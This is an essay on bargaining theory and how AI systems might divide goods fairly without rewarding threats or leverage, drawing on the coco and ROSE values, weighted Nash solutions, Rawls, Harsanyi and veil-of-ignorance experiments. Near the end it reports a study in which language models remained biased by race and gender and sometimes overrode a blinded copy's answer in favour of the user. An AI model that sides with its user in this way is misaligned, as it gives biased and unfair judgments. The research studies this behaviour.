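Some theorists have looked for a formula that would deal with threats without a list of forbidden acts. A useful starting point is the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1 dollar, and they split the customers evenly if they choose the same place. Without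 an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first earns 300 dollars and the second earns 100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at 680 dollars, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport.

Kalai and Kalai divide any such game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each player receives half of the total, so the vendors choose the option that earns 680 dollars in total and get 340 each. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Both do best there by going to the beach, which gives the first vendor (300 − 100)/2 = 100 and the second −100. Adding the two parts gives the first vendor 440 dollars and the second 240. The first vendor earns 600 dollars at the beach and pays the second 160 to stay at the airport.

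The coco value prevents waste, because the parties always reach the highest total and nobody carries out a threat. Threats still affect how that total is divided, since a player does better in the competitive part if it can hurt the other at little loss to itself. When people can pay each other, the coco value gives the same answer as Nash's 1953 theory, so party 1 still gets 60 dollars by threatening to spend 5 dollars on hurting party 2 by 25.

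In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of a series on the online forum LessWrong, Diffractor objects that this rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. Someone who acquires the means to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 to refrain, even if they have no interest in causing the harm.

Diffractor blames one of the five axioms behind the coco value, the one requiring that an extra option never lower a player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend it on the grounds that an arbiter should reward people for revealing more options, or at least not punish them. But suppose two drivers are heading for each other, and the first driver's car has never had a steering wheel. The second driver will sensibly swerve. If both cars could steer, the second driver could demand that they take turns swerving. Being able to steer would therefore make the first driver worse off, which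 seems reasonable.

Diffractor's first alternative sets the disagreement point at what each party would do in its own interest if the talks failed. Party 1 would not spend 5 dollars to hurt party 2 for nothing, so removing that threat returns the split to 50/50. But if party 1 can collect 40 dollars elsewhere, it would still do so, and the split stays at 70/30. Many situations have several possible fallbacks, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. A reader of the post added that the rule gives people a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. If party 1 came to enjoy hurting party 2, and valued that pleasure at 1 dollar more than it cost, the threat would be sincere and party 1 would get 63 dollars.

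Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. In the simple divide-100 cases, it is the average of two results, one for each party going first and taking as much as the other would still accept. With d = (40, 0), party 1 gets 100 dollars if it goes first and 40 if party 2 does, for an average of 70. A threat to hurt party 2 whatever happens gains party 1 nothing, because it reduces the total by at least as much as it reduces the least party 2 would accept.

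| Case | Coco value | Sincere fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 has an honest fallback of 40 | 70/30 | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| Party 1 can spend 5 to hurt party 2 by 25 | 60/40 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Party 1 would gain 1 by hurting party 2 by 25 | 63/37 | 63/37 | 51/49 |
| Party 2 would lose 40 if talks failed | 70/30 | 70/30 | 50/50 |

Party 2's potential loss does not affect the ROSE value in the last case because party 1 cannot take more than the whole 100 dollars, however badly party 2 needs a deal. For the same reason, the student and the professor would toss a coin over the forms. But this protection depends on which deals are possible. If party 1 could also demand 40 dollars of party 2's savings, it would take 140 dollars when it went first, and the split would be 70/30 again.

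The ROSE value resists threats, but unequal need still affects the split. When party 2's utility is the square root of its money, the ROSE value gives it about 44 dollars, more than Nash's 33 but less than half. Party 1 can also still profit from a conditional threat to hurt party 2 only if it refuses a demand, although the profit depends on what party 1 stands to gain and no longer grows with the harm.

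The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studies a different way of dealing with threats, called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose both parties would carry out their threats if talks failed, leaving them at (−20, −30). If their AI agents agreed on a milder substitute that left them at (−2, −12), failure would do much less damage. The difference between the payoffs would still be 10, so the split would stay at 55/45. Such changes need not shift bargaining power, which the group sees as a strength. That should make them easier for a strong party to accept, but they don't help a worker with a poor fallback.

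### Unequal weights

A designer could instead give the weaker party more weight in the formula. Nash's symmetry axiom gives both parties the same weight, and Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that dropping it leads to a family of weighted solutions. Multiplying a party's gain by a weight would change nothing, as the ten-token example showed, so the weights have to be exponents. If party 1 has weight a and d = (40, 0), the solution maximises

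(x − 40)ᵃ × (100 − x)¹⁻ᵃ.

At the maximum, a/(x − 40) equals (1 − a)/(100 − x), so x = 40 + 60a. Equal weights (a = 1/2) give the usual 70 dollars, and an even split requires a = 1/6.

Economists normally use such weights for the opposite purpose. Gerchak (2015) explains in *On the non-symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that they introduced weights to reflect negotiators' different powers.

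No single weight cancels leverage in every case. If party 1's fallback is d₁, an even split requires a weight of a = (50 − d₁)/(100 − d₁), which is 3/8 for a fallback of 20 dollars and 1/2 for no fallback. A designer who always used 1/6 would leave party 1 with only about 17 dollars when it had no fallback. A low fixed weight also makes the fallback matter more. Each extra dollar of fallback raises party 1's share by 1 − a dollars, which is 50 cents with equal weights but 83 cents when a = 1/6. If neither party has a fallback but party 2 is poor, as in the square-root curve, an even split requires a = 1/3. The designer would therefore need a new weight for each dispute, and would have to decide what split was fair before finding it.

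### Does the correction already contain the answer?

If the designer already knows that 50/50 is fair, a formula with a weight of 1/6 adds nothing. A milder version of this objection applies to corrected baselines and floors, as it did to Gauthier's proviso, because each relies on a moral judgment made before the bargaining starts.

Contractarians would like to avoid this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism, they hold that a contract can secure cooperation only if its starting point and procedures are fair, and so they derive fairness from the needs of cooperation. Moehler's floor is one such attempt, but Messina and Wiens conclude that it relies on more than self-interested rationality can supply.

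A defender of corrected bargaining can accept that some moral judgments must be made before the bargain starts, and reply that a few modest ones may be easier to agree on than the final division. People who disagree about the right wage may still agree that stolen money should not count and that nobody should have to bargain while hungry. The bargain can then settle what those judgments leave open. Suppose two housemates start from equal positions and have to share the chores. Their equality does not determine who cooks, but if one hates cooking and the other hates cleaning, a simulated bargain can find an arrangement that suits them both.

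This reply is weaker when there is only one thing to divide. In the divide-100 case, setting the baseline already determines the split, so there is nothing left to bargain over. Party 1 can also work out that lowering its baseline from 40 dollars to zero will cost it 20 dollars, so it has as much reason to object to the new baseline as to the even split.

### When the stronger party can refuse

None of these corrections changes what party 1 can do without an agreement. If it can get 60 dollars elsewhere, the uncorrected Nash split is 80/20. A system that sets both parties' starting points at zero will recommend 50/50, and party 1 may refuse, collect its 60 dollars and leave party 2 with nothing.

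To avoid this, the designer can divide the money from the corrected baseline and use party 1's real fallback only as a lower limit on its share. The system would then recommend 50/50 for any fallback up to 50 dollars, and 60/40 for a fallback of 60. The alternating-offers model gives the same results for an outside option. With a fallback of 60, party 1 still has some leverage, since party 2 gets 10 dollars less than an even share, but party 1 gets only enough to stay in the deal.

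The method would also help the worker whose employer could keep 70 of the day's 100 dollars by hiring someone else. The Nash solution gave her 20 dollars. If the system recommended 50, she might lose the job and be left with the 10 dollars she could earn from odd jobs. With the employer's fallback as a limit, the system would recommend 30 for her, which leaves the employer 70.

The system may not know whether party 1 would refuse an even split. Suppose party 2 can either take a certain 40 dollars or ask for 50 and get nothing if party 1 refuses. Asking for 50 is better on average only if the chance that party 1 accepts is above 80 percent. For a poor party with the square-root curve, the chance has to be above 89 percent. Party 1 also has a reason to exaggerate its fallback, so the system should ask for evidence of it.

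### Advising and deciding

The weight a possible refusal deserves depends on whether the AI system advises people or decides for them. Levine and colleagues want their approach both to guide an AI agent's own actions and to help people with their moral decisions.

Because an adviser leaves both parties free to walk away, it cannot get party 2 more than party 1 will agree to, and advice that ignores this may hurt the person it is meant to help. But the adviser does not have to describe the best available terms as fair. It can tell party 2 that an even split would be fair, but that party 1 will probably refuse anything under 60 dollars, so 40 is the most party 2 is likely to get. Party 2 can then accept, hold out or look for a better alternative. If the adviser reported only the 60/40 split as its moral conclusion, party 2 might never learn that it was making a concession.

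Other systems make the decision themselves, for example by assigning shifts or dividing money they already control. If party 1 cannot veto the decision, there is no practical need to reward it for being able to leave. A system that gave it 70 dollars anyway would create an advantage that party 1 could not have obtained by refusing. Similarly, participants in the donation experiments stopped favouring the better-placed person when the division did not require anyone's agreement.

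A system that imposes its decisions needs a different justification, however. If party 1 could have had 60 dollars elsewhere and the system forces it to take part for 50, party 1 has lost 10 dollars without agreeing to it, so this is not a contract by Levine and colleagues' definition. The designer would have to defend the division as fair in itself and explain what gives the system the authority to impose it. Otherwise, the result would be the domination that Levine and colleagues wanted to avoid.

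The two roles can also affect each other. Kalai and Kalai note that the prospect of arbitration can serve as a threat in negotiations, or as a fair lower bound on what each side expects. Suppose either party can take the dispute to an AI arbiter that divides the 100 dollars evenly and costs each of them 5 dollars. The disagreement point is (45, 45), and the ordinary Nash solution is 50/50. Party 1 would accept this if it could get 40 dollars elsewhere, but if it could get 60, it would leave unless it had to follow the arbiter's decision.

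## Can a veil of ignorance take leverage out of the bargain?

Party 1 can object to a corrected baseline because it can work out how much it will lose from the correction. A veil of ignorance prevents this by having people choose the terms before they know which party they will be.

Suppose two people are going to share 100 dollars, and a coin toss will decide which of them has 40 dollars to fall back on if the talks fail. They have to settle the division before the toss. Each person's utility is the square root of the money they receive. If they agree that whoever gets the fallback will have 70 dollars, each of them has an equal chance of 70 and 30, which is worth

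(√70 + √30) / 2 = 6.92.

An even split is worth √50, or 7.07, to each, so they both prefer it. Neither can hold out for more, because failing to agree would leave both with the same prospect, an even chance of 40 dollars or nothing. Raising the fallback to 45 dollars would improve that prospect equally for both, and they would still choose 50/50.

They prefer the even split only slightly, because each would value the 70/30 gamble as highly as 48 dollars for certain, about 2 dollars less than the even split. If they valued money linearly, they would be indifferent between the even split, the 70/30 gamble and a coin toss for the whole 100 dollars. The veil removes party 1's leverage, but the case for equality then depends on people's attitudes to risk.

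### One chooser instead of two

Behind the veil, the two people have the same information, the same chances and the same utility curve, so they rank every division in the same order and neither has anything to concede. For this reason, Gauthier refused to follow Rawls.

A designer might welcome the change, since working out one person's choice takes less computing than simulating a negotiation. People's differences can still count if the chooser picks a general rule. Someone who did not know which housemate they were would still want each to do the chore they mind less. But no one here speaks for the person who hates cooking, so the system has to know about that dislike already, and no one would correct a mistake about it.

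### Harsanyi's gamble and Rawls's caution

John Harsanyi and John Rawls both used hidden positions and reached different principles. In Harsanyi's version, the chooser has an equal chance of becoming each person and maximises expected utility. For n people, that means choosing the arrangement with the highest average:

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that the result is utilitarian, so hiding people's identities does not by itself give priority to the worst off.

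Rawls hid more from his parties, who, according to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, know nothing of their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. He also gave them no probabilities with which to calculate an average. He argued that people who might have to live with a terrible outcome, and could not tell how likely it was, would follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement whose worst position was best. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) sets out the principles Rawls expected them to choose. Under these principles, everyone gets the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and any remaining inequalities in goods such as income and wealth must work to the greatest advantage of the least advantaged.

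In the coin-toss example, both versions recommend 50/50. Both also favour the poorer party. If one of the two people had 10,000 dollars in savings and the other had nothing, a chooser who might turn out to be either would give all 100 dollars to the poorer one, whereas the Nash solution gave that person 33.

The versions lead to different conclusions about the worker's wage. Suppose one employer has ten workers, and each person's utility is the square root of their day's income. The table compares the low wage with the high wage that eliminates one worker's job, with and without the fund that supports that worker.

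| Arrangement | Employer | Workers | Average utility | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wage | 800 | ten at 20 | 6.64 | 20 |
| High wage, one job lost | 450 | nine at 50, one at 10 | 8.00 | 10 |
| High wage with a fund | 450 | ten at 46 | 8.09 | 46 |

Harsanyi's chooser would take the high wage even without the fund. A maximin chooser would then keep the low wage, because the high wage would leave the unemployed worker worse off than anyone is now. Both would choose the fund if someone included it among the options. Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions rather than for a single workplace, and at that level there is more reason to consider such a fund.

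Harsanyi's version also needs a common scale for different people's utilities. For Braithwaite's two musicians, the two men's scores add up to 1.22 for an evening of Luke's piano and 1.5 for an evening of Matthew's trumpet. Someone with an equal chance of being either man would therefore have Matthew play every evening. Matthew's threat to make a noise plays no part in this result, but Luke does no better than under the Nash solution. If Luke's scores counted double, Luke would play every evening instead. Rawls avoids comparing utilities by counting goods such as income instead of satisfaction.

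Either version can help the baker's penniless customer in a way that a corrected baseline cannot, because a chooser who might turn out to be the customer would want bakers to give away spare bread. But the veil protects only those people the chooser might turn out to be. Levine and colleagues ask who has less bargaining power than an infant. An infant gains from the veil only if the designer includes infants among the people the chooser could become.

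### When people learn who they are

A coin toss for all 100 dollars is a good deal behind the veil for people who value money linearly, but after the toss, the loser has good reason to demand another. Ken Binmore built his account of fairness around this problem in *Natural Justice* (2005). He thought people evolved to use something like the original position, Rawls's name for the situation behind the veil, to settle everyday questions of fairness. But a society has no outside authority that can hold its members to a hypothetical agreement. An agreement therefore lasts only if, once people learn their positions, nobody can gain by breaking it alone and nobody wants to go back behind the veil to renegotiate.

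In Binmore's theory, this condition rules out arrangements in which luck decides who is favoured. With an outside enforcer, the parties would maximise a weighted sum of utilities, much as Harsanyi said. Without one, they would equalise their weighted gains, which is closer to Rawls. Binmore thus reached a fairly egalitarian rule without assuming that people are extremely cautious.

Bargaining power can still affect the split. Binmore measures gains from the existing state of affairs, so if party 1 already has a secure fallback of 40 dollars, equal gains again produce a 70/30 split. Agreements must also enforce themselves, so if party 1's fallback is 60 dollars, it would abandon an even split once it knew its position, whatever the two people said behind the veil. If they foresee this, they will choose 60/40 from the start, which is worth 7.04 to each of them on the square-root curve. An even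 split that later collapsed would be worth only 3.87, because one of them would end up with 60 dollars and the other with nothing.

Leverage can also enter less obviously, through the weights. To equalise gains, people have to agree on how to weigh one person's benefit against another's, and Binmore thought they learn these comparisons from their culture. If custom holds that a dollar means twice as much to a servant as to a master, equal gains leave the servant with 33 dollars out of 100. Binmore argued that if the balance of power stays the same for long enough, the weights will adjust until the fair division matches the Nash solution. For example, a poor party 2 with the square-root curve gets 38 dollars if the full 100 counts equally for both sides. Increasing the weight on each unit of party 2's utility by about 15 percent lowers its share to Nash's 33. In Binmore's theory, fairness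 can still produce a different result from hard bargaining when circumstances change faster than the weights do.

Taking the weights from human judgments carries a serious risk. Participants in experiments on negotiations favoured the better-placed person, so a model trained on their answers could learn weights that already reflect that person's advantage. The system could then reason from behind a veil of ignorance and still reproduce the existing balance of power.

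### Agreeing on rules before the cases arise

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had defended a milder version of the veil in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their parties know who they are but bargain over general rules that will apply for a long time. Someone who cannot predict which side of future disputes they will be on has a reason to choose rules that are fair to both sides. This is more realistic than the full veil, since real people can use it when they write a constitution or a club's rules.

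A veil of ignorance depends on real uncertainty about who will be the stronger party, and a small departure from even odds is enough to undo it. If utility is the square root of the share received, someone choosing a rule for a single future dispute prefers a 70/30 split in the stronger party's favour to an even split when their chance of being that party is above about 55 percent. Over many disputes, good and bad results average out, and the threshold falls towards 50 percent.

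The device fails if party 1 expects to be the stronger side nearly every time. A landlord, for example, does not expect to become a tenant, and the professor will not be a graduate student again. Without a general rule, the two parties would bargain over each case and split it 70/30. The average shares they expect from those bargains become the disagreement point when they bargain over the rule, so party 1 would reject an even split.

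### What if everybody did that?

Levine and colleagues come closest to the veil in their account of universalization. A person deciding whether to litter, vote, speed or recycle, for example, asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They suggest that people may also use this question to choose between rules, including rules about how much weight to give strangers, and they call for experiments to test the idea.

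Universalization works well in the littering case because people are in much the same position. Each gains a little by dropping a wrapper and loses a lot if everyone litters, so nobody is better placed than the rest to bargain for an exemption.

The student and the professor are in different positions. Everyone could follow a rule that gives the forms to whoever needs the paper more, or everyone could take turns. Asking what would happen if they did shows the consequences of each rule, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a benefit to professors against a burden on students. The system could ask which rule the two sides would accept, but that brings leverage back. It could instead use a veil of ignorance and ask which rule someone would choose without knowing their rank.

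Universalization removes one kind of leverage, the power to demand an exception for oneself alone. Other leverage remains, hidden in the choice of rule. For example, an employer who proposes that every employer may pay whatever a worker will accept passes the test, but the worker still gets 20 dollars.

In their article on moral psychology, Levine and colleagues leave the veil to future work. They raise it while discussing why people feel obliged to give others more than those people could have gained by bargaining, and they offer two explanations that do not need it. A shopkeeper may treat a passing stranger as courteously as a regular customer out of habit, or people may be generous to look like good partners to others who do have something to offer. Even if either explanation is true of human beings, it would not give an AI system a reason to treat the worker better.

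Two of the commentaries that Levine and colleagues replied to in June 2026 address this gap. *Altruism and normative bargaining* argues that explaining altruism may require more emphasis on what people would agree to under normative conditions and less on bargaining under actual ones. A veil is one such condition. The commentary adds that spelling out this kind of bargaining raises important research questions. For a designer, one of these is who chooses the conditions, because that choice can determine the result as much as a corrected baseline can.

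*The veil and the deal* proposes that people first classify a situation as calling for a rule or a case-by-case judgment. If it calls for a rule, they try to discover an existing one or work out a plausible one. The commentary predicts that people will look for rules when poor coordination would have serious consequences, as in air-traffic control. It also expects them to look for rules with strangers in public, more than with family and friends, who know one another's preferences and expect care and concern.

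If that is right, ordinary life already contains a thin veil of ignorance. Someone in a queue does not know how badly the next person needs to be served, and guessing may seem rude, so nobody can use another person's need as leverage. An AI system that knows a lot about everyone in the queue could lift this veil by treating each person's place as negotiable. It would protect people better by recognising that the situation calls for a rule, if the rule is decent. The commentary also suggests that people try less hard to follow a rule, and excuse themselves more easily, when they think it is only hypothetical. A rule that a system invents from behind a veil may have the same weakness.

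### What people choose behind a veil

Philosophers have disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and experimenters have since tested this. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants, all living in the United Kingdom. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus, with the help of an AI assistant. The four had fields of very different quality. The other three members were bots, though participants in most of the studies believed they were people.

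Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. Under one, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Under the other, it would collect as many trees as possible by helping the players who already had the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as without it. Two larger studies, with about 890 people each, found smaller effects. The odds were 2.6 times as high in a written version of the task, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 72 percent, and 2.2 times as high in a live video game version. In a fourth study, the odds were 4.5 times as high even though participants knew that the other players were bots. The fifth replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle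 B", leaving only charts of the results, and found no clear effect. Reading about "disadvantaged" players may therefore be part of what makes people think about fairness.

The researchers then gave participants new fields and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. This comes close to Binmore's condition that an agreement must survive once people know their positions. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off would now lose by it. Of these, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The other third of the veil group switched, even though the second round was only hypothetical.

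In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent of the variation in choices among participants behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2 percent. The fairness figure may be too high, because participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst off will naturally call that fair. Still, the bonus was at most £1.50, and few people are very cautious about such a sum. Harsanyi had predicted that people would maximise the total return, but most participants behind the veil chose Rawls's principle, though apparently more from a concern for fairness than from the caution Rawls described.

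Participants had only two principles to choose from, so they couldn't express a preference for something in between. Weidinger and colleagues review earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues in which participants supported principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and otherwise raise the total.

The studies show that a veil can restrain the self-interest of the person choosing, but they provide less evidence about leverage, because no participant needed anyone else's consent or could walk away to something better. The setting resembles a donation, where people already tend to favour the disadvantaged. To test leverage, an experiment would have to give one player a fallback, let the players negotiate and hide the roles from some of the pairs.

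How the experimenter describes the choice also matters. Bruner and Lindauer (2020), in *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, report that participants in earlier experiments agreed almost unanimously, but on different social arrangements depending on the exact circumstances of choice. They therefore asked participants which description of the original position they found most compelling. The evidence suggested that no single version could serve the purpose philosophers had intended. They also found no robust relationship between the principles people preferred and the versions of the original position they preferred, so an egalitarian will not necessarily endorse the veil.

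A designer therefore cannot assume that people who would accept the results of a veil of ignorance also accept the procedure, or the reverse. Weidinger and Gabriel, two of the researchers behind the 2023 studies, told Nautilus that such experiments cannot by themselves determine the principles for AI, and that determining them requires democratically legitimate methods.

### Can a system reason as if it did not know?

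People have trouble ignoring information they already have, and so do at least some language models. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers with and without information about the person's race and gender, measuring the difference in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7.

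| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The figures are average distances from the answers the same model gave when it really did not know. Telling a model to imagine a veil partly reduced its systematic favouring of some groups, but its individual answers were further from the blind ones than they were with no instruction.

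Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves that had not seen the original conversation. Facts left out of the question cannot affect the copy's answer, so this method does not depend on the model's ability to ignore them. When told to answer as if they did not know, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 35 percent of cases and Qwen in 8 percent. Some of their questions still gave away the person's gender by using "he" or "she". The models mostly accepted the copy's answer but sometimes overrode it in favour of the user. Today's best models are well ahead of both and may follow such instructions better.

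Deleting information about race works in a loan decision because race should not matter there. Deletion works less well in a bargain. If the designer removes everything about the student's career, the copy cannot use leverage against her, but it also cannot see that a delay would hurt her. Rawls's parties know that some people are badly off, but not whether they are among them. The copy should therefore receive a full description of both positions without being told which one is the user's.

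Even a copy that has no idea who its user is could favour the party with more leverage if the designer asks it what the two parties would agree to. The participants who judged negotiations between two strangers had no stake in the outcome, and they still favoured the person in the stronger position. The designer also has to change the question, and ask which division someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being either party.

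The wording of that question can change the answer. Suppose the employer could pay all ten workers 50 dollars without cutting any jobs, and keep 500. A chooser with an equal chance of being each of the eleven people prefers this to the low wage, by 8.46 to 6.64. But a prompt worded "you do not know whether you will be the employer or a worker" could be read to mean that the two roles are equally likely. On that reading, the chooser prefers the low wage, by 16.38 to 14.72, because they have a 50 percent chance of being the one rich person. Neuman recommends testing language models with both sets of probabilities.

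Neuman also suggests comparing the judgments a model makes ordinarily, when it is assigned an identity, and when it does not know which position it will occupy. The tests could use invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that the model cannot rely on familiar opinions about real ones. Neuman thinks a language model might come closer to Rawls's chooser than a person can, because it has no class, race or childhood of its own. But its training may have taught it the outlook of the people and institutions that produce the most text.

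A copy behind the veil also cannot tell whether party 1 will accept its answer, so another part of the system has to check the answer against the real fallbacks.

Gabriel's use of Rawls suggests applying the veil earlier, to the institutions that determine people's alternatives. Gabriel argues that uncorrected markets will leave some people so badly off that they have to accept whatever the rich and powerful offer. Someone who did not know their place in society would want to prevent that, for instance with a guaranteed income for people who cannot find acceptable work. If such a guarantee gave party 2 a fallback of 30 dollars, the Nash solution would change from 70/30 to 55/45, without anyone having to conceal anything during the bargain. An AI system advising two people on a contract cannot create that guarantee, but systems that help decide who receives welfare, housing or credit already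 affect how well people can manage without a deal. Gabriel argues that principles of justice should apply to those systems for this kind of reason.
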